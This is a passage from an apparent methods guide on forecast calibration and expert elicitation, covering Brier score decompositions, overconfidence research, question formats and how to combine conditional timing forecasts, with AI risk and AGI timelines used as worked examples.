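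Yates also proposed an alternative decomposition, which does not require sorting forecasts into groups:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (average forecast − b)² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The squared difference measures any general tendency to expect the event too often or too rarely. The covariance is b(1 − b) multiplied by the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for those that didn't. That gap is 32 percentage points for Expert A (66% against 34%) and 4 points for Expert B. But A's forecasts also vary far more. Their variance adds 0.16 to A's score and the covariance term subtracts 0.16, so A's greater knowledge doesn't improve the score. Yates uses the term "excess variability" for variance beyond the minimum needed to produce the gap, and interprets it as a response to things unrelated to the event.

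He tried this on 38 students and faculty members who forecast 20 college basketball games. Their average Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Home teams won 65% of the games, but the forecasters gave them an average chance of only about 51%. The variance of the forecasts was about ten times the minimum needed to distinguish wins from losses as weakly as they did.

### Coverage against accuracy

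An expert who answers only easy questions will look good on most measures. Suppose two experts know the same things. Each is 90% sure and right 90% of the time on 50 easy questions, and 60% sure and right 60% of the time on 50 hard ones. One answers everything and is right 75% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.165. The other answers only the easy questions and is right 90% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration curve would not show why their scores differ.

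The fairest remedy is to require experts to give a probability for every question, even those they would rather skip. The two experts then get the same score, because their thresholds for answering no longer affect the comparison. The organiser can also work out afterwards how each would have done at any coverage, for instance by comparing accuracy on the half of each expert's answers with the highest probabilities. If some answers are still missing, the organiser can compare experts on the questions they all answered, although those may be the easy ones.

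A long tournament cannot realistically require forecasters to answer every question. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a compromise in which a forecaster working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same experimental group. Skipping hard questions therefore gave no advantage over people who answered them and scored near the median, though it could still help someone who expected to score worse than that. The researchers excluded these substituted scores from their results.

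Letting experts choose their questions also assumes that they can tell which questions they know most about. Yates asked his basketball forecasters how well they knew the teams in each game. When they felt they knew little, their forecasts moved strongly towards 50%, but their ratings of their own knowledge had practically no correlation with the accuracy of their forecasts. A forecast of 50% from such a person may reflect balanced evidence or no evidence. Yates noted that his forecasters were amateurs and that professionals might judge their own knowledge better.

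### How many forecasts a check needs

Small samples can make calibrated experts look miscalibrated. If events given 70% happen 70% of the time, the observed share will usually fall within about 28 percentage points of 70% in a group of 10 forecasts, within 9 points in a group of 100, and within 3 points in a group of 1,000. Suppose an expert's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time. An organiser would need about 85 of those forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If the expert spread forecasts evenly over ten probability levels, that would mean about 850 in all. Detecting an average overconfidence of 3 points requires more than 1,000 independent forecasts. A test with ten or twenty questions can therefore catch only gross miscalibration. The same limit applies to the calibration test Roger Cooke devised for weighting panel members.

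Noise also inflates the calibration error in Murphy's decomposition, because squared differences cannot cancel out. A perfectly calibrated expert who makes 100 forecasts, ten at each level from 5% to 95%, will have a calibration error of about 0.017 on average. With 50 forecasts it will be about 0.034, nearly as large as Expert A's. The same noise makes resolution look better than it is. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the decomposition therefore gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve.

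Using more groups makes this worse. If every forecast has its own group, the correction replaces each forecast with the outcome, so even an expert with no skill gets a perfect corrected score. Siegert mentions smoother methods that avoid this overfitting, such as fitting a logistic curve to the whole record. Estimating the correction on some of the questions and testing it on the others is another safeguard.

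Adding people does not make up for a shortage of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking 1,000 people whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If most confidently choose Ireland, most of the answers will be overconfident, but they will all come from one question. Pooling experts' forecasts can also hide individual differences, since an overconfident expert and an underconfident one may look calibrated together.

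### Laboratory overconfidence and the hard–easy effect

In the classic laboratory experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state a probability from 50% to 100% that they chose correctly. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) reports that in many such tasks, accuracy rises from 50% to only about 80% as stated confidence rises from 50% to 100%. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports that people are typically correct on 75% of the answers to which they assign a probability of 90%.

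Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people would be better calibrated if they compared their feelings of confidence before turning them into numbers. They had 175 people answer 50 questions on cards, sort the cards into three, four, five or six piles by confidence, and then put a probability on each pile. On average, participants were 72% confident and 60% correct, much like people who had answered the same questions in the ordinary way. Restricting people to three piles made them less willing to say they were certain, but it didn't make their certainty more reliable. When participants did claim certainty, they were still wrong about 20% of the time.

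Researchers also repeatedly found that people were overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, usually with the crossover at about 75% correct. They proposed several psychological theories to explain this pattern, which became known as the hard–easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that much of it is a statistical artefact of sorting questions by difficulty after the answers are in.

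Four sets of questions are enough to illustrate their argument. Suppose that people are 75% confident on every set and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. By luck, they get 80% right on two sets and 70% on the other two. An analyst who calls the 70% sets "hard" and the 80% sets "easy" will find 5 points of overconfidence on the hard sets and 5 points of underconfidence on the easy ones. The same bad luck makes a set look hard and people look overconfident. The problem is worse with forecasts of single events. If a question counts as "hard" when most experts got it wrong, experts will look overconfident on hard questions almost by definition.

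The ends of the scale add to the effect because random slips can only lower a report from 100% when a person feels certain, and only raise it from 50% when a person is guessing. These slips therefore create some overconfidence on hard questions and some underconfidence on easy ones.

One remedy, which Juslin and colleagues took from Klayman and colleagues, is to measure a topic's difficulty with half the questions and overconfidence with the other half. In 17 data sets from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy before correction. After this correction and another for the ends of the scale, it fell by 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined. An organiser can avoid this problem by sorting questions by something known in advance,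 such as how far ahead the forecast is.

The choice of questions also affects measured overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 samples of two-choice questions. In 35 of them, researchers had drawn the items at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 people. In the other 95, they had chosen items less systematically, which tends to favour questions with surprising answers. Average confidence was 73% for both groups, but people got 72% of the random questions right and only 64% of the selected ones. Overconfidence was therefore about 1 point on the random questions and 9 points on the selected ones. Among harder samples matched at 65% correct, it was 5 points on random questions and 10 on selected ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the difference.

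The review covers general knowledge, not specialists' forecasts, but it is also relevant to testing experts. If organisers choose seed questions (test questions with known answers) because the answers are striking, that choice may create the overconfidence they measure.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

Weather forecasters were the clear exception in the early research. Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated and suggested that this might be due to years of daily practice with probabilities. Yates reproduces a calibration curve from a 1977 study by Murphy and Robert Winkler for a Chicago forecaster who predicted rain or snow 12 hours ahead. The points lie close to the diagonal, which indicates good calibration, but the forecaster's resolution was far from perfect. Frederick Sanders summarised years of research on weather forecasting and found that calibration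 error usually made up only a small part of the Brier score. Forecasts for four days ahead were worse than those for one day ahead largely because they had less resolution.

Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts, published in 2005, was much less encouraging. Moore and colleagues report that the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 points on long-term forecasts within their own fields. People forecasting short-term outcomes outside their expertise were overconfident by only about 3 points. Dilettantes were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise. The most and least overconfident groups differed in both expertise and time horizon, so these comparisons do not prove that specialist knowledge damages calibration. The experts also had no training in using probabilities, no reward for accuracy, and little prompt feedback.

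### The geopolitical tournament

A later tournament gave forecasters much of what Tetlock's experts had lacked. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, set questions on world events for five competing research groups, including the Good Judgment Project, to which Moore, Tetlock and their colleagues belonged. The project's analysis covers 2,860 volunteers, 344 questions and almost 495,000 forecasts over three years. The agency avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, and most questions closed within a year. Forecasters had to give a probability for every possible outcome, could update their forecasts whenever they liked, and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard. Most were well educated, but the organisers did not select them for subject expertise.

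Moore and colleagues compared the probability forecasters gave to the outcome they rated most likely with how often that outcome occurred. Average confidence was 65.4% and accuracy was 63.3%, so overconfidence was 2.1 points (their summary gives about 3%). Confidence and accuracy rose together as each question neared its closing date. In the last week of a question, the average Brier score was 0.14, close to the 0.13 of meteorologists forecasting the next day's rain.

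The worst errors came from people who claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of the total and came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened were especially unreliable.

The organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The hour-long online training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned about overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a quiz with feedback on confidence.

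| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence, and the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year. Working in teams mainly improved accuracy, and the difference between trained and untrained teams was not statistically significant. The lasting effect of a single hour is surprising, because an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff followed its training with 22 hour-long test sessions. Moore and colleagues suggest that regular feedback may have helped sustain the effect.

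Training cannot explain most of the good calibration, because even untrained people working alone were overconfident by only about 4 points. Experience within the tournament cannot explain it either, because forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Self-rated expertise on a question was also a poor guide to accuracy or calibration. Moore and colleagues contrast their result with the 9 points of overconfidence in the review by Juslin and colleagues, but that figure comes from the selected general-knowledge questions. The tournament forecasters look less exceptional when compared with the 1 point of overconfidence found on randomly drawn questions.

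After two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the other four groups. By then the project had set apart its most accurate forecasters, called superforecasters. Moore and colleagues excluded the superforecasters' second- and third-year forecasts, so the good calibration they report does not depend on that group. People chosen for an outstanding record probably owe some of it to luck, so a fair test of superforecasters uses questions that open after they are selected.

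## Asking for an answer first, or for probabilities on every answer

In the classic laboratory experiments on calibration, people chose one of two answers and then said how sure they were of it. Forecasters in the geopolitical tournament put a probability on every outcome, and they were overconfident by only about 2 points. The two groups differed in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the form of the question mattered. Several experiments have varied the form directly, and their results conflict.

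A two-stage question asks for an answer first and then for confidence in that answer. A one-stage question asks for a probability on every possible answer at once. Suppose a volcano could next erupt from its summit, its northern flank or its southern flank. An interviewer could ask a volcanologist about it in either way:

- **Two-stage:** "Where will the next eruption come from: the summit, the northern flank or the southern flank? How probable is it that your answer is right?"
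- **One-stage:** "How probable is it that the next eruption will come from the summit, from the northern flank and from the southern flank? Your three probabilities should add up to 100%."

Suppose a volcanologist believes an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring at the summit, 40% on the northern flank and 10% at a third site. Asked for an answer and then its probability, the volcanologist will say "the summit, 50%". This leaves out the 40%, which an official responsible for the villages on the northern flank needs. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so both forms of the question collect the same information. If people still give different numbers under the two forms, the form of the question has influenced them.

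### Why the form might matter

Choosing an answer first might make people too sure of it. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) propose in *Option fixation* that people notice which answer feels more familiar, search their memory with that answer in mind, and build an explanation of why it is true. People tend to find their own explanations convincing, so they become confident without giving the other answer much thought. If this is right, a question that makes people consider every answer should lower their confidence.

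Another, less welcome reason why listing every answer could lower confidence is partition dependence, the tendency for people's probabilities to depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Campbell (2024) cites research on it by Fox and Clemen in *Elicitations of Confidence*, a dissertation comparing the two forms. People tend to give some probability to every answer on a list, and those who know little tend to spread it evenly. Someone who knows nothing about the volcano might put 33% on each of the three places, which makes 67% for an eruption from a flank. If the list contained only "the summit" and "a flank", the same person might put 50% on a flank, 17 points lower, with no change in the evidence.

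Campbell also describes how two-stage questions could produce lower confidence. If the confidence scale runs from 0% to 100%, people who feel very unsure can choose one of two answers and then report 30% confidence in it. In a one-stage question with two answers, the higher probability cannot be below 50%.

### Writing down reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether people are overconfident because they neglect the evidence against their choice. Volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions in the ordinary two stages, choosing an answer and then giving a probability. For another ten, they first wrote down all the reasons they could think of for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength. Among the 68 people with usable data, overconfidence fell from 9 points to 3. Average confidence fell from 72% to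 70%, and the share of correct answers rose from 63% to 67%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own.

In their second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer, then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each before giving a probability. Writing a reason in favour barely changed overconfidence, which was 9.8 points on ordinary questions and 9.4 on questions with a written reason. Writing a reason against reduced it from 7.4 points to 5.2. That fall could have been due to chance, but the improvement in calibration error was statistically significant. People who wrote one reason of each kind improved by about a point.

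People found it hard to argue against their own answers. When Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people for an opposing reason, they had to drop 11 who wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The rest may have been unusually open to contrary evidence. Sieck and colleagues report that later researchers had trouble reproducing the benefit of asking for opposing reasons. An interviewer loses little by asking for the best reason against an answer, but can't count on it to remove overconfidence.

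### Choosing an answer before giving a probability

Experiments have tended to find that people are less overconfident when they have to choose an answer explicitly than when they do not, the opposite of what we would expect if choosing an answer made people fixate on it. Sieck and colleagues cite several studies with this result, including Ronis and Yates's *Components of probability judgment accuracy* (1987), which compared three response methods.

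Sieck and colleagues tested the effects of choosing an answer and of judging each answer separately, which was another way to draw attention to both. They gave 184 students 30 two-choice questions about personal finance, such as which type of car insurance covers damage to your own car after an accident you caused. One group chose an answer and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. Another group made no choice and gave the two answers probabilities that added up to 100%. The other two groups judged each answer as if it had appeared alone in a true-or-false test, and one of these groups chose an answer first.

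Among students whose probabilities had to add up to 100%, those who chose an answer first were less confident than those who did not. They used a scale that started at 50%, so answers below 50% can't explain the difference. Sieck and colleagues suggest that a second request for information makes people search their memory again, this time being more likely to consider the answer they rejected.

The experiment also produced some evidence of fixation. The researchers paired each correct answer with either a tempting wrong answer or a less tempting one. Under the standard two-stage method, the less tempting wrong answer improved accuracy by 0.68 standard deviations but raised confidence by only 0.15, so students' confidence depended little on how good the alternative was. When students chose first and then judged the answers separately, accuracy improved by about the same amount and confidence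 rose by 0.67. Separate judgements also reduced overconfidence.

Part of that reduction may come from the arithmetic. A student who judges answers separately can give 80% to one and 40% to the other, and Sieck and colleagues converted these figures into a single probability by dividing 80 by 120, which gives 67%. McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) explain in *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks* how the probabilities should change when someone learns that exactly one of two previously independent statements is true. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients have illness A and 40 have illness B, and that having one illness doesn't change the chance of having the other. Then 48 patients have only A and 8 have only B, so if a patient has exactly one of the illnesses, the probability that it is A is 48 out of 56, or 86%.

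The doctor's confidence in A should therefore rise from 80% to 86%, while the simpler conversion would lower it to 67%. The two answers to a finance question are rarely independent, so 86% would not always be correct for a student either. An organiser who asks about each answer separately has to choose a conversion, and that choice can determine whether the method appears to lower confidence. Asking for probabilities that add up to 100% removes the need to choose one.

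### Spreading probability over a full range of outcomes

A numerical question, such as how many points a football team will score, can have many possible answers. An organiser can ask it in one stage by dividing the possible scores into ranges and asking for a probability on each. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, randomly assigned people either to do this or to state a range that they were 90% sure contained the truth. The 90% ranges calculated from the full sets of probabilities were wider than the ranges people stated directly, and they contained the truth more often.

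Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, questioned this result because the two groups had expressed their uncertainty in different ways. People who see eight ranges may feel obliged to assign some probability to each, even those they consider impossible. Their implied 90% range would then widen without any change in their beliefs.

Hu and Simmons measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In their ten preregistered studies, American online participants made predictions about sports games or about other participants' preferences. Some also put probabilities on the full range of outcomes. Everyone then said how likely their prediction was to be right, or to be within a few points. The researchers expected that estimating probabilities for the full range would reduce overconfidence, but it usually increased it.

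In one study, 583 American football fans predicted teams' scores. On average, they gave their predictions a 60.5% chance of being within five points of the truth, but only 37.7% were. Fans who had first done the exercise of putting a probability on every range of scores were about 4 percentage points more confident in their predictions than fans who had only made a prediction. In a study of 1,816 people predicting preferences, such as the share who would choose Thanksgiving over Christmas, the exercise raised confidence by between 4 and 5 percentage points, and the rise was similar whether people made their prediction before or after it. Some of the ten studies found no significant effect, including the first, which compared the exercise with stating a 90% range.

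Two later studies of basketball predictions, with about 2,000 people in total, separated the effect of thinking about many outcomes from the effect of giving them probabilities. Some participants only ticked the ranges that might contain the final score, and their confidence did not differ significantly from that of people who had only made a prediction. Confidence rose by about 5 points when participants gave probabilities for the ranges, whether or not they had ticked the possible ranges first. Hu and Simmons suggest that people see most of their probability gathered around their own guess and conclude that the guess must be good. In follow-up studies, most people whose confidence rose said that the exercise had made their prediction seem likelier or the alternatives less plausible. Many of those whose confidence fell said that it had reminded them of outcomes they had overlooked.

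The basketball studies also supported the criticism of the earlier research, because more than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to ranges they had just declined to mark as possible. In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, Hu and Simmons also reproduced the wider 90% ranges that Haran and colleagues had found. The same exercise can therefore widen people's ranges and make people more confident in their best guess. In the football study, people's willingness to bet on a prediction was more closely related to their stated confidence than to the width of their ranges, which favours the measure that Hu and Simmons used.

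Their result concerns how confident people say they are in a best guess after completing the exercise. An organiser who uses only the probabilities from the exercise does not depend on that later judgement. Those probabilities may still be too concentrated or too evenly spread across the list, so the organiser has to check their calibration separately.

### The largest direct comparison

Campbell compared the two forms in seven experiments, three exploratory and four preregistered. In the first preregistered experiment, Study 4, 247 students at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at pairs of images and judged which contained more dots. The easy pair had 67 and 43 dots, the medium pair 50 and 58, and the hard pair 80 and 82. The one-stage group set a slider for each image, and Campbell rescaled the two numbers to add up to 100%. The two-stage group chose an image and then rated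 their confidence in that choice on a single slider from 0% to 100%.

Average confidence in the favoured image was 70.7% in the one-stage group and 55.0% in the two-stage group. The one-stage group was right 79% of the time and the two-stage group 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the two-stage group, 114 of the 369 responses (31%) put confidence in the chosen image below 50%. The share was 20% for the easy pair and 45% for the hard one. Excluding those responses shrank the gap in average confidence between the groups from 15.8 points to about 3.6.

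Dropping the low responses probably overstates their importance, because it removes many of the least confident judgements from one group and none from the other. Campbell's averages imply that the low responses averaged about 28%. If each had been 50% instead, the two-stage average would have been about 62%, leaving a gap of 9 points. The low responses account for much of the difference, but how much depends on what those people would have said if the scale had started at 50%.

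The other preregistered experiments recruited online workers:

| Participants and task | One-stage confidence (share correct) | Two-stage confidence (share correct) | Two-stage responses below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 247 students, dots | 70.7% (78.8%) | 55.0% (83.1%) | 30.9% |
| 700 online workers, dots | 71.9% (78.1%) | 64.9% (79.9%) | 14.5% |
| 503 online workers using the form they preferred, dots | 68.1% (76.4%) | 64.6% (81.2%) | 12.3% |
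| 968 online workers, ages of faces, with a prize | 81.4% (68.8%) | 77.0% (66.8%) | 7.9% |

One-stage questions produced higher confidence every time. In the three experiments with online workers, the difference was no longer statistically significant once Campbell removed the responses below 50%. Familiarity with the form did not eliminate such responses. Of the workers who could choose, 366 preferred the two-stage form, many because it seemed simpler, but 12% of their responses were still below 50%. In the last experiment, participants earned tickets in a lottery for $50 through a quadratic scoring rule that rewarded accurate probabilities. Responses below 50% were rarer there, but they still made up 15% of the responses to the hard question.

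In the dot experiments, people were right more often than they expected to be, so higher confidence was an improvement. In the experiment with faces, people were already overconfident, and the one-stage group was slightly more so. Each person saw only two or three pairs of images, which is too few to measure calibration in general. But the experiments show that the form of a question can change average confidence by several points without a significant change in accuracy.

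### Choosing an answer and giving it less than 50%

If exactly one of two answers is right, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Someone who gives the chosen answer 30% must therefore give the other one 70%, and should have chosen that one. The minimum probability for the most likely answer falls as the number of possible answers rises. With four, it is 25%, so 30% would be sensible.

In an exploratory experiment, Campbell asked people why they gave such responses. Of the 300 two-stage responses, 30 were below 50%. Each time, the survey pointed out what the number implied about the other image and asked whether the person had meant it. People confirmed their choice of image in 25 cases and the percentage in 23, and they wanted to switch to the other image in only 6. Most of these responses were therefore not slips or changes of mind.

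The written explanations suggest that many people were using the scale to show how sure they felt. Several said that low confidence in one image did not mean they favoured the other. One wrote that "0% would mean I have no idea", although someone with no idea which of two answers is right would give each a probability of 50%. On a scale where 0% means a pure guess and 100% means certainty, 30% corresponds to a probability of 65%. An organiser can't safely convert everyone's answers this way, because some people use the scale as intended and others make mistakes.

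People may also judge the chosen answer on its own. If someone thinks one statement is 40% likely to be true and another is 20% likely, both numbers are coherent as long as both statements could be false. If the statements are independent and exactly one is true, the formula of McKenzie and colleagues gives the first a probability of 73%. A related problem is that people may doubt the list is complete. Some of Campbell's students wondered what to do if they thought both images had the same number of dots.

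A low number may also reflect an expert's unwillingness to commit. A volcanologist who chooses "the summit" and adds "but only 30%" may mean that the evidence is too weak to defend in public. The 30% would then reflect the volcanologist's threshold for giving an answer rather than how likely they think that answer is. The interviewer should ask what the number means and record the reply.

### Which form to use

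No question format reliably corrected overconfidence in these experiments. Choosing an answer first lowered confidence in the finance quiz and in Campbell's studies, but for partly different reasons, because only Campbell's scale allowed responses below 50%. Putting probabilities on every outcome widened people's ranges and usually increased their confidence in a best guess. The participants were students and online workers, and Hu and Simmons say their results can't show how experts would respond.

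The better reason to use one-stage questions is that they provide a probability for every answer. They also make incoherent responses easy to spot and don't require an expert to commit to an answer. Their main weakness is that the list of answers can influence the probabilities. Organisers can check for this by giving some experts a list that combines several answers into one, then comparing its probability with the total that other experts give those answers separately.

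The order of the questions also matters. Students tested by Koriat and Goldsmith were more cautious about volunteering answers after rating their confidence in every one, so asking for probabilities first may make experts more reluctant to give a firm answer. Asking for a firm answer first can change the probabilities. If the probabilities matter most, it makes sense to collect them first and to compare willingness to answer only among experts who were asked in the same order.

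### An interview about one AI question

The following interview is a synthesis of these findings, and none of the experiments tested it as a whole. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The question is: "What is the largest financial loss that any official investigation published by 31 December 2030 will attribute to an AI agent acting outside its authorised scope?" The possible answers are:

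- A: less than $100 million, including no such finding.
- B: at least $100 million but less than $1 billion.
- C: $1 billion or more.

1. **Agree on the question.** The interviewer asks the expert to describe an outcome that would be hard to classify, such as an investigation that blames both an agent and its operator. They settle the rule for such cases and confirm that exactly one answer must turn out to be right.

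2. **Ask for reasons.** The expert gives the best reason for expecting each answer, and then the best reason why the answer that seems most likely could be wrong. The interviewer does not ask which answer the expert would choose.

3. **Ask for all the probabilities.** The interviewer explains that each number should be the chance that the answer is right, whatever the quality of the evidence. An expert who considers all three equally likely should put about 33% on each, and 0% means that an answer is impossible. Suppose the expert gives 80% to A, 15% to B and 5% to C.

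4. **Check what the numbers mean.** The interviewer points out that they imply a one-in-five chance of a loss of at least $100 million, and asks whether that seems right. If the expert says it sounds too high, the list may have drawn too much probability towards B and C, and the expert can revise the numbers. The interviewer keeps both versions and the reason for the change.

5. **Ask about a firm answer.** Once the probabilities are on record, the interviewer asks: "Would you be willing to tell a parliamentary committee, without giving a probability, that the largest loss will be below $100 million?" Suppose the expert declines. The interviewer then asks how probable an answer would have to be before the expert would state it firmly to that committee, and the expert says 90%.

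6. **Record the replies separately.** The record shows probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, no firm answer, and a stated threshold of 90% for this audience. If the expert now wants to change the probabilities, the interviewer asks what new consideration has come up. A worry about how the committee might react is a reason to withhold a firm answer, but it does not make a large loss any more or less likely.

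A colleague with the same probabilities and a threshold of 75% would tell the committee that the loss will stay below $100 million. The interview records show that the two experts differ only in their thresholds.

An expert's stated threshold for giving a firm answer may not match their behaviour. If they claim a threshold of 75% but decline to answer firmly at 80%, the interviewer should record the mismatch and ask about it. The expert may fear a false reassurance more than a false alarm, and so have a different threshold for each answer.

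### When an expert refuses to give a number

The right response depends on why the expert refuses. An expert who finds the question vague needs a clearer one. If the answer depends on some other event, such as whether a law passes, the interviewer can ask for a separate probability for each case. An expert who worries about being quoted may agree to give a number if the organisers can keep it confidential.

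Some experts have an opinion but dislike turning it into a percentage. The interviewer can ask them to compare the event with a known chance, much as the matching-probabilities method does. For example, the interviewer describes a bag of 100 balls, 10 of them red, and asks whether drawing a red ball is more or less likely than an official finding of a loss of at least $100 million by the end of 2030. If the expert says the finding is more likely, but says the red ball is more likely when 40 balls are red, the expert's probability is between 10% and 40%. If the expert considers the finding more likely when 15 balls are red, less likely when 25 are, and can't decide in between, the interviewer should record "15% to 25%" rather than invent a more precise figure.

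The interviewer should ask which event is more likely, not which the expert would rather bet on, because a preference between bets can depend on more than what the expert believes. The first number mentioned may also influence the answer, so approaching the range from both ends is sensible. Very small probabilities need finer comparisons than a bag of 100 balls allows.

An answer of 50% can mean "I don't know". Campbell reports that Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin asked students how likely they were to experience events such as a bombing at their university, and found far more answers of 50% than the real risks could justify. The interviewer can ask whether the event is as likely as a coin landing heads. An expert who meant "I don't know" can then try the comparison with the bag.

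If the expert still refuses, the organisers should record the refusal and the reason for it. If they entered 50% instead, they would be inventing a belief, and if they ignored the refusal, they would be assuming that experts who refuse think like those who answer. Suppose eight of ten experts give an average probability of 12%. If the other two had both said 1%, the average would have been 9.8%, and if both had said 50%, it would have been 19.6%. The organisers can publish all three figures and state that two experts gave no number.

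## Splitting a forecast into whether, when and under what conditions

The question in the interview about AI agents was how large the losses would be by a fixed date, the end of 2030. Organisers often ask instead when something will happen, and an expert who names a year has to assume that it will. Suppose a volcanologist gives a dormant volcano a 40% chance of erupting this century and thinks that, if it does, the eruption is as likely to come before 2060 as after. The volcanologist, if pressed for a year, says 2060. So does a colleague who has the same view of the timing but is certain that the volcano will erupt this century. The volcanologist thinks an eruption by 2060 is 20% likely and the colleague thinks 50%, but an official who hears only the year cannot know that they disagree.

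### Asking whether before asking when

The remedy is to ask for the probability that the event happens by some distant date, and then for its timing on the assumption that it does. For any earlier year:

P(by that year) = P(by the distant date) × P(by that year, if it happens by the distant date)

For the volcanologist, this gives a 40% × 50% = 20% chance of an eruption by 2060. The distant date should fall after the period that matters to the forecast's users, because the remaining 60% covers both a later eruption and no eruption at all.

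The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI specialists and skilled forecasters, used this split in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers, from which the last two rows of this table follow by multiplication:

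| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| If it happens, probability that it comes by 2031 | 25% | 25% |
| If it happens, probability that it comes by 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| Implied probability by 2031 | about 16% | about 18% |
| Implied probability by 2035 | about 31% | about 35% |

Anyone who remembers only "50% by 2035" will overstate the experts' implied probability by 19 percentage points. The split also shows that experts and superforecasters agree about the timing, but superforecasters are more confident that the event will happen at all. The experts' answers imply a 31% chance of an event from 2036 to 2050 and a 38% chance of no event by then. If none has happened by the end of 2035, the chance of one in the following 15 years would therefore still be 31/69, or 45%.

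The same wave included a plain "when" question about the year the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The remaining 25% covers both later years and "never", and the answers do not show how it divides between them. This matters mainly for events that may never happen.

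Even when a question separates whether an event will happen from when, people summarising the forecast can leave out the probability that it happens at all. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists gave the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, as judged by a majority vote of the panel. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% probability. Assuming AGI does exist before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% probability that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

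The heading above these results describes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Interpolating linearly between the last two points puts the 50% mark at about 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median of 2047 needs the same correction, since they also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

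### Why multiplying medians is only approximate

The figure of 31% for a harm event by 2035 multiplies one group median by another, and the two medians may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| | Event by 2050 | By 2035, if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Expert C | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 60% | 50% | 18% |

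The medians multiply to 30%, but the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2035 is 18%. If A and C exchanged their views on timing, the products would be 81%, 30% and 2%, and their median would be 30%. Multiplying medians gives the right answer when the experts rank in the same order on both questions, so that those who find the event most likely also expect it soonest. That is plausible for harm from AI, but it can't be confirmed from the medians alone. Averages have a similar problem. In the table, the averages multiply to 28%, while the average of the products is 19%.

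Organisers should therefore multiply each person's own two answers before taking a median. Elsewhere in the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise calculated the share of catastrophic risk due to AI separately for each respondent. This precaution matters most when experts disagree widely, as these do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

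An expert who gives an event a probability of zero cannot sensibly say when it would happen. That expert's overall probability is still zero, and organisers should include it in the combined forecast. Otherwise, the forecast will reflect only the experts who think the event is possible.

### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Organisers can fix a year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it by 2050?"), or fix a probability and ask for the year ("By what year is it 50% likely?"). If an expert is coherent, both answers lie on the same curve of cumulative probability against year, so an expert who answers 50% to the first question should answer 2050 to the second.

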